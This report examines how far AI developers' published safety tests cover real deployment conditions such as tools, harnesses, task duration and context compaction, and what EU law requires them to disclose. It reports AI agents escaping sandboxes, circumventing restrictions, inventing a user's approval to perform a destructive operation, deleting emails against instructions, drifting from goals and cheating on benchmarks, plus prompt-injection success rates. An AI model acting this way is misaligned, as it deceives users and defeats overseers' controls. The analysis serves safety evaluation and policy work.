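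Some protections depend on which interface a customer uses. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions and can pause the conversation. It covers Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, but not in the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the Responses API can trigger an alert but not an automatic pause, because the system can't link them into one conversation.

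Safety tests can also have weaker safeguards than the products. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

### When a different model answers

The 9.26% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 in coding mostly reflects the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The test requests resembled hacking closely enough to trigger Fable's cybersecurity classifier, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, handled 95% of those that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable answered. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, again only when the fallback model responded.

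A safeguard against helping hackers thus seems to have made the system more likely to obey planted instructions. This doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted every attack. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, which may have made Opus 4.8 an easier target, and the requests that triggered the classifier may have differed from the rest. Fallback made little difference on Gray Swan's other benchmark, where attacks succeeded about 0.06% of the time through the fallback model and 0.07% against Fable directly.

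Fallback is much less common in ordinary use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said fallback happened in under 5% of sessions on average. But an average across all customers is not much help to a security company whose ordinary work a classifier flags as hacking. The test results for Opus 4.8 matter at least as much to such a company as those for Fable.

### What carries over to a changed setup

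A deployer who changes the tested setup can still learn something from the published result, depending on the change. If the deployer only adds a step in which a person approves each payment, unauthorised payments should become rarer, provided the person reads the requests. If the deployer removes a system prompt or confirmation policy used in the test, the published result may be far too optimistic. A new prompt or tool could make the model's behaviour safer or less safe than it was in the test.

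A finding of no attacks needs particularly careful interpretation. When OpenAI placed vulnerable services beside very difficult hacking challenges, Astra never attacked the services. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The UK institute also used difficult hacking challenges, and found attacks on outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet.

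Deployers can also run a small test of their own, and large effects don't take many runs to find. Suppose the failure rates in two setups are $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs in each setup. For failure rates of 40% and 6%, like Fable's on suicide and self-harm, $n$ is about 20. For 3.4% and 3.0%, like Astra's in the office tests, it is about 30,000. The formula is a little optimistic for small samples, and conversations based on the same scenario aren't fully independent, so 50 would be a safer number than 20. That many conversations in the deployer's own product would probably reveal a gap as large as the one between claude.ai and the bare API.

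## Does safety behaviour change when a task runs for hours or days?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its staff's access to a new model because the model had misbehaved in ways that existing safety tests had missed. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it kept looking for ways around technical restrictions where earlier models had stopped, in one case for an hour.

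OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just single actions, and can pause it. OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. But it published no failure rates from before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the model improved.

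A half-hour test of the new model would have missed the incident that took an hour. Longer tests of the older models might not have revealed anything, because those models stopped trying. Both the new model's greater persistence and the longer runs contributed to the misbehaviour, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer, so the effect of duration can change from one version of a model to the next.

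### Longer deadlines and longer chains of tasks

OpenAI published more detailed results in September 2026, when it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and follows up by email, text message or Slack. A "time budget" setting guides how long it works.

To find out whether the time budget affects safety, OpenAI repeated several of its tests of Astra with budgets of four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours and one year. The model received a deadline and tools to check a simulated clock and to wait. The repeated tests included those with workplace warnings and those with an unavailable search tool.

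| Simulated-time budget | Ignored a warning | Didn't mention the missing search tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| One year | 15.0% | 2.5% |

Neither failure rate rose steadily with the budget, and OpenAI concluded that the budget had no meaningful effect on how often Astra ignored warnings. It cautioned that the one-year setting was the least familiar to the model. Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in that setting, so the slightly lower rate may mean that it did less rather than that it was more careful. At all four budgets, Astra never carried out an action that a reviewing model had denied.

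The results were more worrying when OpenAI gave dots several tasks in a row. Each run had an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same working environment. What a dot was authorised to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI's graders flagged 8.6% of the runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. All the violations were of moderate severity, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or making an unrequested edit to a shared document.

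The two tests probably gave different results because only the chain of tasks changes what has already happened to the model. A time budget changes how much time the model is told it has, but runs in the warnings test begin just after the model has encountered the barrier, so a model with a one-year budget starts with no more history than one with a four-minute budget. In a chain, the model has accumulated files, decisions and permissions from earlier tasks, and each new task is another opportunity to overstep.

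The tests also differed in how clearly they stated the limits, since a warning is explicit but the dots in the chained tasks had to work out what was allowed. In a further test, OpenAI changed the scope or permissions of a single task partway through, and dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs. They passed all 17 runs in which the permissions changed explicitly, and the four failures involved somewhat ambiguous limits. Astra's main difficulty may therefore be with unstated limits rather than long runs. Testing a chain of ten tasks with explicit limits would help settle this.

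A longer chain should produce more violations simply because it contains more opportunities for them. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends predicting the result of a long run from tests of its separate stages, then comparing the prediction with the actual result. An agent that completes 80% of repairs should complete four in a row about 41% of the time, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. If it does so only 10% of the time, the number of repairs alone does not explain the result.

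A rough version of this comparison is possible for dots. The shorter chains contained seven tasks in total and the longer ones twelve. If every task carried the same independent chance of a violation, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply

$$1-(1-0.086)^{12/7} \approx 14.3\%$$

over twelve. The observed 19.7% is higher, although the gap could be chance if the number of runs was small. Some violations may also depend on pairs of tasks. Information can leak from any earlier task into any later one, and the number of pairs rises from 21 to 66. If each pair carried the same risk, the expected rate would be about 25%. The real figure lies between the two predictions, so the increase doesn't require Astra to have become more careless as it worked.

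This calculation assumes that a violation anywhere in the chain counted. If the graders looked only at the final task, there were no extra opportunities for a violation, and the whole increase would have to come from the longer history. Results for the twelve-task chains improved when OpenAI set an explicit reasoning budget as well as a time budget, so at least some of the violations seem avoidable.

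More exposure didn't help attackers in the tests of planted instructions. OpenAI sent each of 100 dots 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. However, human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios. It says the remaining known attacks typically need a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

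### Simulated time and elapsed time

No dot worked for a year of real time in these tests. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and published the dots results on September 29. A simulated clock can jump ahead whenever the model waits, so a simulated year can pass quickly.

Simulated time works well for testing whether a model behaves worse, for example by trying more ways around a barrier, when it thinks it has plenty of time. But it doesn't reproduce what builds up over a real year of work, such as thousands of emails, expired passwords, new company rules and repeated compactions. Testers can add such events to a simulation, as OpenAI did with the emails and the changed permissions, but each event then needs its own test. The length of the simulated deadline doesn't show which events the testers included.

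Elapsed time can also mislead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two actions changed anything outside the agent, and they mattered far more than the other 96. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

A run can also be long because something has gone wrong. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If a developer compared short and long runs of the same task and found more violations in the long ones, the extra time might not be the cause, because an agent that is stuck may both take longer and be more likely to break a rule.

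Averages can hide failures that affect only some long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly related to how full the context window is. Vending-Bench tests competence more than safety, but the same pattern would make safety failures easy to miss. If one run in ten went badly wrong, a developer who tested five runs would have a 59% chance of seeing no problem.

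### Drifting away from the goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a simulated stock market where agents had to choose between profit and low emissions. Each agent was instructed to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards greener companies. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

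The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30, with its drifting decisions in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Reasoning models resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal.

In another experiment, the instructions called for low emissions at first and profit later. The newer models again took over from GPT-4o-mini, ten steps after it should have switched to pursuing profit. They drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in the longer version.

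A clean result over 30 steps is therefore weak evidence about step 31 if the history contains another agent's mistakes. This can happen in ordinary products when a harness sends some requests to an older model, as Fable's does, because a newer model might later continue from the older one's work.

The experiments were small. Each stock-market test had ten runs, and the first takeover experiment used the record of a single GPT-4o-mini run. When Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room, they also found that the effect of inherited history depended heavily on the setting. The models they tested are no longer the newest, and their results show that newer models can be much more resistant.

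Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from a user's instructions stabilised over many turns, and that reminders of the goal reduced them. If long-running agents follow the same pattern, a developer could test until drift stopped increasing and reasonably infer how the model would behave in somewhat longer runs. But the experiments used text-rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, not jobs lasting days.

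### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can delete an instruction from an agent's context, and the harness can then remind the agent of it only if it has kept a copy. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting emails. A screenshot shows it continuing after she had repeatedly told it to stop.

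The public record rests on Yue's report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, but a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent deleted the entire inbox, so the extent of the damage is unclear. Yue had tested the agent on a short job and then relied on that result when she gave it a much longer one. The lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she sent new instructions.

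In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident, using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the same sessions. The compaction summary kept the instruction not to delete emails without permission in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%).

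When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction caused much of the problem but not all of it. In one session, the summary also changed the task from "suggest deletions" to "delete promotional emails". An agent that receives such a summary has a reason to delete emails even if it also sees the restriction.

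Compaction makes models more likely to break some kinds of rule than others. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, followed by routine work and then a request that the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule that was still visible in full. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of trials. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for common safety rules, such as not destroying a live database. Models have learned the common rules in training and can often follow them without a reminder, but a company's own spending limit may appear only in the context.

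Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure is a pessimistic estimate for compaction that keeps more detail. In a separate test, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28% as the maximum summary length fell from 300 words to 15. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. In Chen's tests of organisation-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who tested GLM with one summariser couldn't assume the result would hold with another.

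*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of compaction separately from the effect of losing instructions. Its agents worked on legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces where a prohibited action was available but unnecessary. The agents never overstepped the limits on their authority when the summary included those limits, but they did in 87% of runs when the researchers left them out. Because the researchers removed the limits on purpose, the 87% doesn't measure how often such losses occur. In the main experiment, agents committed no violations when the prohibited action was unavailable. A harness that blocks an action outright is safer than one that relies on the agent to remember a rule.

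In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about how often capable models lose instructions during long jobs. They gave agents up to six hours to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

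They also examined 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of the users' requirements survived the next compaction. Wang and colleagues found an average of only 17% when they inserted single instructions into long records and had mostly smaller models summarise them. But many of the requirements in the real sessions described what to build, and compaction lost only 6% of those, compared with 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out what a program is for by rereading its files, but those files may not record an instruction to leave something alone.

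Losing the rules doesn't explain all the misbehaviour in long runs. Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. They suggest that cheating may even cause rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in a summary.

Several remedies look promising. Chen had the harness store the rules separately and restore them word for word after each compaction, which brought violations in the main experiment back to zero and added about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a similar method and preserved more than 90% of instructions.

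Ordinary performance tests may not show the need for any of this. When Salle and colleagues set compaction to begin at 160,000 tokens, the two OpenAI models compacted an average of 15 to 28 times per run. At 380,000 tokens, they and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged two compactions or fewer. The task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed between the two settings. A deployer who lowered the threshold to cut costs could therefore see equally good work from an agent that had many more chances to lose its limits during compaction.

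## What do developers say today about the conditions they tested?

Anthropic gives precise details about the tools, system prompts and numbers of runs in its safety tests, but says much less about how long the conversations and jobs were. OpenAI has published some figures for duration, mostly for its always-on agents, the dots.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. In each chapter, Anthropic states which of the two versions it tested. The table compares some of those tests with two of OpenAI's.

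| Test | Tools and harness | Length or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: single harmful requests | Bare API, and claude.ai with its system prompt | One message |
| Fable 5.1: harmful conversations | The same two settings | "Multi-turn", no number |
| Mythos 5.1: malicious coding requests | Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt | No figure |
| Mythos 5.1: malicious computer use | Screen and command-line tools in a sandbox | No figure |
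| Fable 5.1: planted instructions while browsing | Cowork harness, with and without protections | No figure |
| Mythos 5.1: influence campaigns | Simulated social media platforms | "Multi-week" |
| GPT-6 Astra: workplace warnings | Workplace software and a simulated clock | Four minutes to one year of simulated time |
| Dots: chained tasks | One working environment throughout | 7 or 12 tasks |

In its September card, Anthropic describes most of its methods by referring readers to its July card for Claude Opus 5, so a figure missing from the later card may appear in the earlier one. A deployer still has to consult at least two long documents to learn the conditions of one test.

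The information about tools is good enough to act on. A company that uses Claude Code can see that Anthropic tested the model with the product's standard tools and default system prompt, running 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones ten times each. If the company has replaced the system prompt, it knows the published refusal rate comes from a different setup.

The number of runs is also useful, because it shows how much confidence a clean result deserves. Anthropic's browsing test with full protections, for example, had no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts. With $n$ independent attempts and no successes, a reader can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below

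$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,100 attempts, this limit is about 0.27%. But the attempts came from only 110 environments, and attempts in the same environment are probably similar. Counting each environment once raises the limit to about 2.7%. A reader can work out both figures from what Anthropic published, but not the limit for browsing sessions of a particular length.

Among these Anthropic tests, only the influence-campaign test has a long stated duration, and it provides little evidence about the safety of the released model. Anthropic ran it 48 times on a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, to measure what harm the model could do if it cooperated. The released model refused to take part. The "multi-week" campaign took place on simulated platforms.

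### Why the number of turns matters

Because one bad reply fails a whole conversation in Anthropic's multi-turn tests, the pass rate depends on how many replies the model had to get right. Take Fable 5.1's 60% on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt. If each reply had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would be

$$q = 1-0.6^{1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of replies in a conversation. With five replies per conversation, $q$ is about 10%. With ten it is 5%, and with 30 it is 1.7%.

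If the 60% came from conversations with five replies, the model would pass fewer than 1% of conversations with 50 replies. If the 60% came from conversations with 30 replies, the model would pass about 43% of the 50-reply conversations. These figures assume that replies are independent. In practice, an earlier answer can make a later one safer or less safe, so the figures are only illustrations. But a deployer whose users have long conversations can't make even a rough estimate without knowing how many replies the tested conversations had.

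Anthropic doesn't report the number of turns in these tests, though it would take up less space than the details Anthropic does give. For influence operations, for example, it used 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. Anthropic also warns against comparing scores between subjects, because each has its own grading rules.

Conversation length also seems to have affected the results. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 didn't always maintain a safety judgement through a long conversation. Sometimes it helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes it relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic calls this an area for improvement and says that the claude.ai system prompt partly mitigates it. Deployers learn from this that long conversations are a weak point, but not how many replies in the problems tend to start.

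### Figures that measure something else

Some numbers in system cards measure the testers' work, though they can look like the length of a task or conversation. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. These figures help show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but they don't mean that the model worked on one job for 74 hours. Some of the testers' most successful approaches split a task across fresh conversations.

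Anthropic's automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times per task. It could also return to an earlier point and try again, so 400 calls were not necessarily one 400-turn conversation.

The newer card for Mythos 5.2 includes a 16-hour figure that is also easy to misread. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave groups of people difficult scientific tasks to do with the model. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that finishing within 16 hours would have been impossible without it. The figure measures how much the model helped people, not whether it stayed within its limits over 16 hours of unsupervised work.

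Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models, which can reveal failures outside designed tests. It found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user.

A completion is one output from the model. A long job can contain many completions, so a failure that is rare per completion can become likely over the whole job. Failures may also cluster in long or difficult jobs, which an average over all completions would hide. A failure rate per job, broken down by job length, would be more useful to someone running agents overnight.

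For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal work. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work are probably more representative than tasks that testers invent, at least for companies that write software the way OpenAI does. But a deployer can't tell from the number of tasks how long they lasted, and 54,000 short tasks would be weak evidence about a task that runs for three days.

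### The gaps that developers name

In the September card, Anthropic lists blind spots in its automated behavioural audit, one of its main tests for misaligned behaviour. They include "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios and tasks with very long trajectories" (a trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps) and languages other than English.

Anthropic says it became more interested in what its tests would miss because outside evaluators had caught recent incidents that those tests had not. In one, a partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, partly because the model hadn't hidden its actions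 or altered anything outside the test.

Anthropic comes closest to stating the limits of the conditions it tested in its list of blind spots. Deployers can use the list to see which results to rely on less, but it covers only one test, the audit. The gap in languages, for example, applies to the audit but not to every safety result in the card, because Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests covered seven languages.

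But "thin" and "very long" are too vague to show whether the audit covered, for example, an agent that works for two hours. The list is also incomplete. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to check a near-final draft of the alignment chapter. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate overall but noted that the list left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of tests, which it considers an inherent limit of testing behaviour rather than a temporary gap.

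That is a fair point about very rare behaviours, but it doesn't apply to long jobs or teams of agents. Anthropic can test both, and already does when it measures its models' capabilities. The card's capabilities chapter has separate sections on long context and multi-agent work, and Anthropic reports some of the model's largest gains in long professional tasks. The chapters on safeguards, agentic safety and alignment have no equivalent sections.

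OpenAI's statement about limits is more general. On September 9, OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. This is a useful warning for readers who might treat zero failures as proof of safety, but it applies to every model test, so it can't help a deployer decide which settings need more checking. Anthropic's list is better for that purpose, even without numbers.

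### Conditions that are easy to get wrong

Developers can also state a test condition incorrectly. Earlier system cards included results for Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning without the reasoning a model can do before it answers. Gray Swan, which had supplied those results, found that the models had been thinking, because newer models do so unless the tester turns it off. Anthropic disclosed the mistake and published corrected results.

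In the corrected computer-use results, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it. Before the correction, a deployer who had turned thinking off to save money could have relied on a figure for the wrong configuration. The same error could just as easily affect a stated context length or time limit, so a developer should report these conditions from the records of the test runs, not from the settings it intended to use.

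Whether the model recognises that it is being tested is another condition, but it is harder to record because it depends on how the model interprets the situation. Anthropic looks for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test and that this has influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic reported such signs in 43% of transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count towards the 43%.

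cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. The model might be more careful in what appears to be a test, which would make the published results too optimistic, or it might take more risks because its actions appear to have no real consequences. A deployer needs to know the direction and size of the effect to adjust for it. cheema also finds Anthropic's wording confusing enough that the 43% is hard to interpret.

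OpenAI says evaluation awareness limits how far its alignment results for Astra generalise, and it explains how the tests relate to the model's training. That relationship matters because a model may do well in situations it was trained on and badly in others. Anthropic says its alignment tests don't use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training, except where it notes otherwise.

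Most of Anthropic's alignment tests also run the model in various harnesses rather than in finished products such as Claude Code or Cowork. The setup measurably affects the results. Fable 5.1 with its fallback models scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic notes that the fallback models may be less able to help someone do harm.

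### From test results to safety cases

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had adopted safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI staff and again before public release.

Safety cases could bring developers closer to disclosing the range of conditions they tested. A list of test results can leave out long jobs without anyone noticing. In a safety case for an agent that works for days, the developer has to explain why the evidence applies to work of that length. If the longest test lasted an hour, the developer must either limit the claim to an hour or give a reason to expect the same behaviour later. Even if the reason is weak, a reviewer can see it and object. The benefit depends on how precisely OpenAI states the conditions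 and how much of each case it publishes. If only OpenAI's staff can read a case, it may improve the company's decisions, but deployers won't learn from it when to end a session.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument can deal with untested conditions. Anthropic bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims. One is that it expects little harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

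An explicit assessment is also easier to revise. After the incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". But the report is about catastrophic harm, and most deployers have more ordinary concerns. A company whose agent sends invoices wants to know whether the agent will still respect a spending limit after six hours, and it can't learn that from an overall rating of "low".

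Anthropic already publishes much of what a statement of tested range would need on tools and harnesses, but it falls far short on length and duration. OpenAI's figures for simulated time and chained tasks cover only a few tests. Some of the gap would be easy to close. Anthropic's alignment assessment for the September card produced tens of thousands of transcripts, and software can count the turns, tool calls and tokens in each one. Anthropic could publish the typical and maximum values for every test without running new tests. If the longest run was two hours, customers who leave agents working overnight would know that they were relying on an extrapolation from shorter runs.

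## What do existing rules on AI require developers to state?

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to tell business customers how much text the model accepts, but not how much of that range its safety tests covered. Another duty in the Act comes much closer to requiring developers to state the range they tested, but it applies only to AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and doesn't begin until December 2027.

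California requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general conditions on its use, and New York has passed a similar law. The most detailed American rule covered prediction software in hospitals, but the federal government finalised the rule's removal in October 2026.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it for certain purposes, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices is also high-risk. The company that sells a high-risk system must give instructions for use to its deployers, a term the Act uses only for organisations that use a finished system. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product is a "provider" of that product.

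The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the instructions must contain. Suppose a company builds a hiring agent on a commercial model and sells it to employers. The company must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that employers can expect and against which the agent "has been tested and validated". It must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. If the company has found that the agent ranks candidates less accurately after reading 300 applications in one session, it must tell employers.

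The duty is less clear if the company never tried more than 50 applications. Article 13 doesn't explicitly require a list of untested conditions. For accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, it covers circumstances that are "known and foreseeable", while for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, it covers any "known or foreseeable" circumstance. Read literally, only the wording on risks covers a problem that the company could have foreseen but didn't know about.

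The difference could matter for compaction, which researchers have shown can delete a user's rules. A regulator could reasonably call such a loss foreseeable. If the lost rule was to disregard candidates' ages, the hiring agent could discriminate, which threatens a fundamental right. The company would then have to warn employers even if it had never tested a session long enough to trigger compaction. But the difference in wording may be a drafting accident, and no court can settle the question under Article 13 until the duty begins.

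Article 13 also covers some safety behaviours more clearly than others. Resistance to planted instructions falls under cybersecurity, and staying within authorised limits is arguably part of robustness. Refusal of harmful requests could come under the item on risks, which extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Honest reporting is not clearly covered, although a false report that a job succeeded might count as inaccurate output.

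The duty was to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028. The delay gives companies time to adapt to technical standards. Many of these are still in development, so the groups writing them could still specify how a company should report the length, tools and duration of its tests.

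### General-purpose models

Anthropic and OpenAI have separate duties as developers of general-purpose models. These took effect on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires each developer to prepare one set of documentation for regulators and another for companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

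The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give companies that build on their models. This includes the format of the model's inputs and outputs and "their maximum size (e.g. context window length, etc.)". A developer whose model accepts one million tokens could satisfy this item by stating that figure, even if it tested the model's refusals only up to 200,000 tokens.

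Annex XII requires developers to describe how the model interacts with outside software and which tools or infrastructure a company needs to integrate it. It doesn't require them to say which tools were available during safety tests, and it doesn't mention task duration. Developers must give some information about the data used for "training, testing and validation", but no item requires them to share test results.

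Article 53 does contain a broader requirement that the documentation give companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The maker of the hiring agent could argue that it can't describe the agent's robustness without knowing where the underlying model becomes unreliable. The developer could reply that the maker can test its own product, and that legislators listed the context window and would have listed the tested length too if they had wanted it. Article 53 also protects trade secrets.

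The maker's argument is strongest when the developer has found a weakness. If tests show that a model refuses less often at 500,000 tokens, that is plainly a limitation of the model. A lack of tests at that length is harder to call a limitation, since the model might behave well there. A developer could therefore have more to disclose because it tested more.

Regulators can get much more information about tests. Under Article 53, every developer must document its testing process and evaluation results and give this documentation on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, to describe their evaluation strategies, results, criteria and metrics, and their method for identifying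 limitations.

Annex XI requires developers to give regulators a model's test results and the format of its inputs and outputs, but not their maximum size. Annex XII requires that size, including the size of the context window, in the documentation for companies building on the model, but doesn't require the test results. A regulator can easily find the size of the context window on a product page, but a company building on the model has no comparable way to find unpublished tests.

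The Commission can amend both annexes to keep up with technological change, so it could add the tested length alongside the context window without rewriting the Act. It can also specify measurement methods for Annex XI, particularly for computing resources and energy use. It has no equivalent power for Annex XII, so two developers might still measure "tested length" differently.

The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from providing either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, so some deployers won't receive either. Many of the models in the experiments on long conversations were small and open, and their developers may qualify for this exemption.

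Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, but those that don't must show compliance in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories have 14 days to send the required documentation to companies building on their models, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The Code recommends publishing this documentation but doesn't require it. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the Code's chapter on transparency covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI. A separate chapter on safety and security covers the additional evaluation details for systemic-risk models.

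### When a safety justification would fail

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that part of the Code. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Before releasing a model, a developer must write a Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

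This requirement could lead developers to state something very close to a tested range. If a developer's justification depends on tests lasting up to an hour, a ten-hour job is an obvious condition under which the justification might fail. But the Code doesn't specify which kinds of conditions developers must consider. A report could discuss stolen model weights and new ways of defeating safeguards without mentioning job length.

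The rules on testing are more specific about tools. Developers must test a model under conditions that match its expected use, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To determine that use, they can consider planned products and known products built on similar models. A developer that intends to sell an agent with a browser and a command line therefore shouldn't rely only on tests of the model alone.

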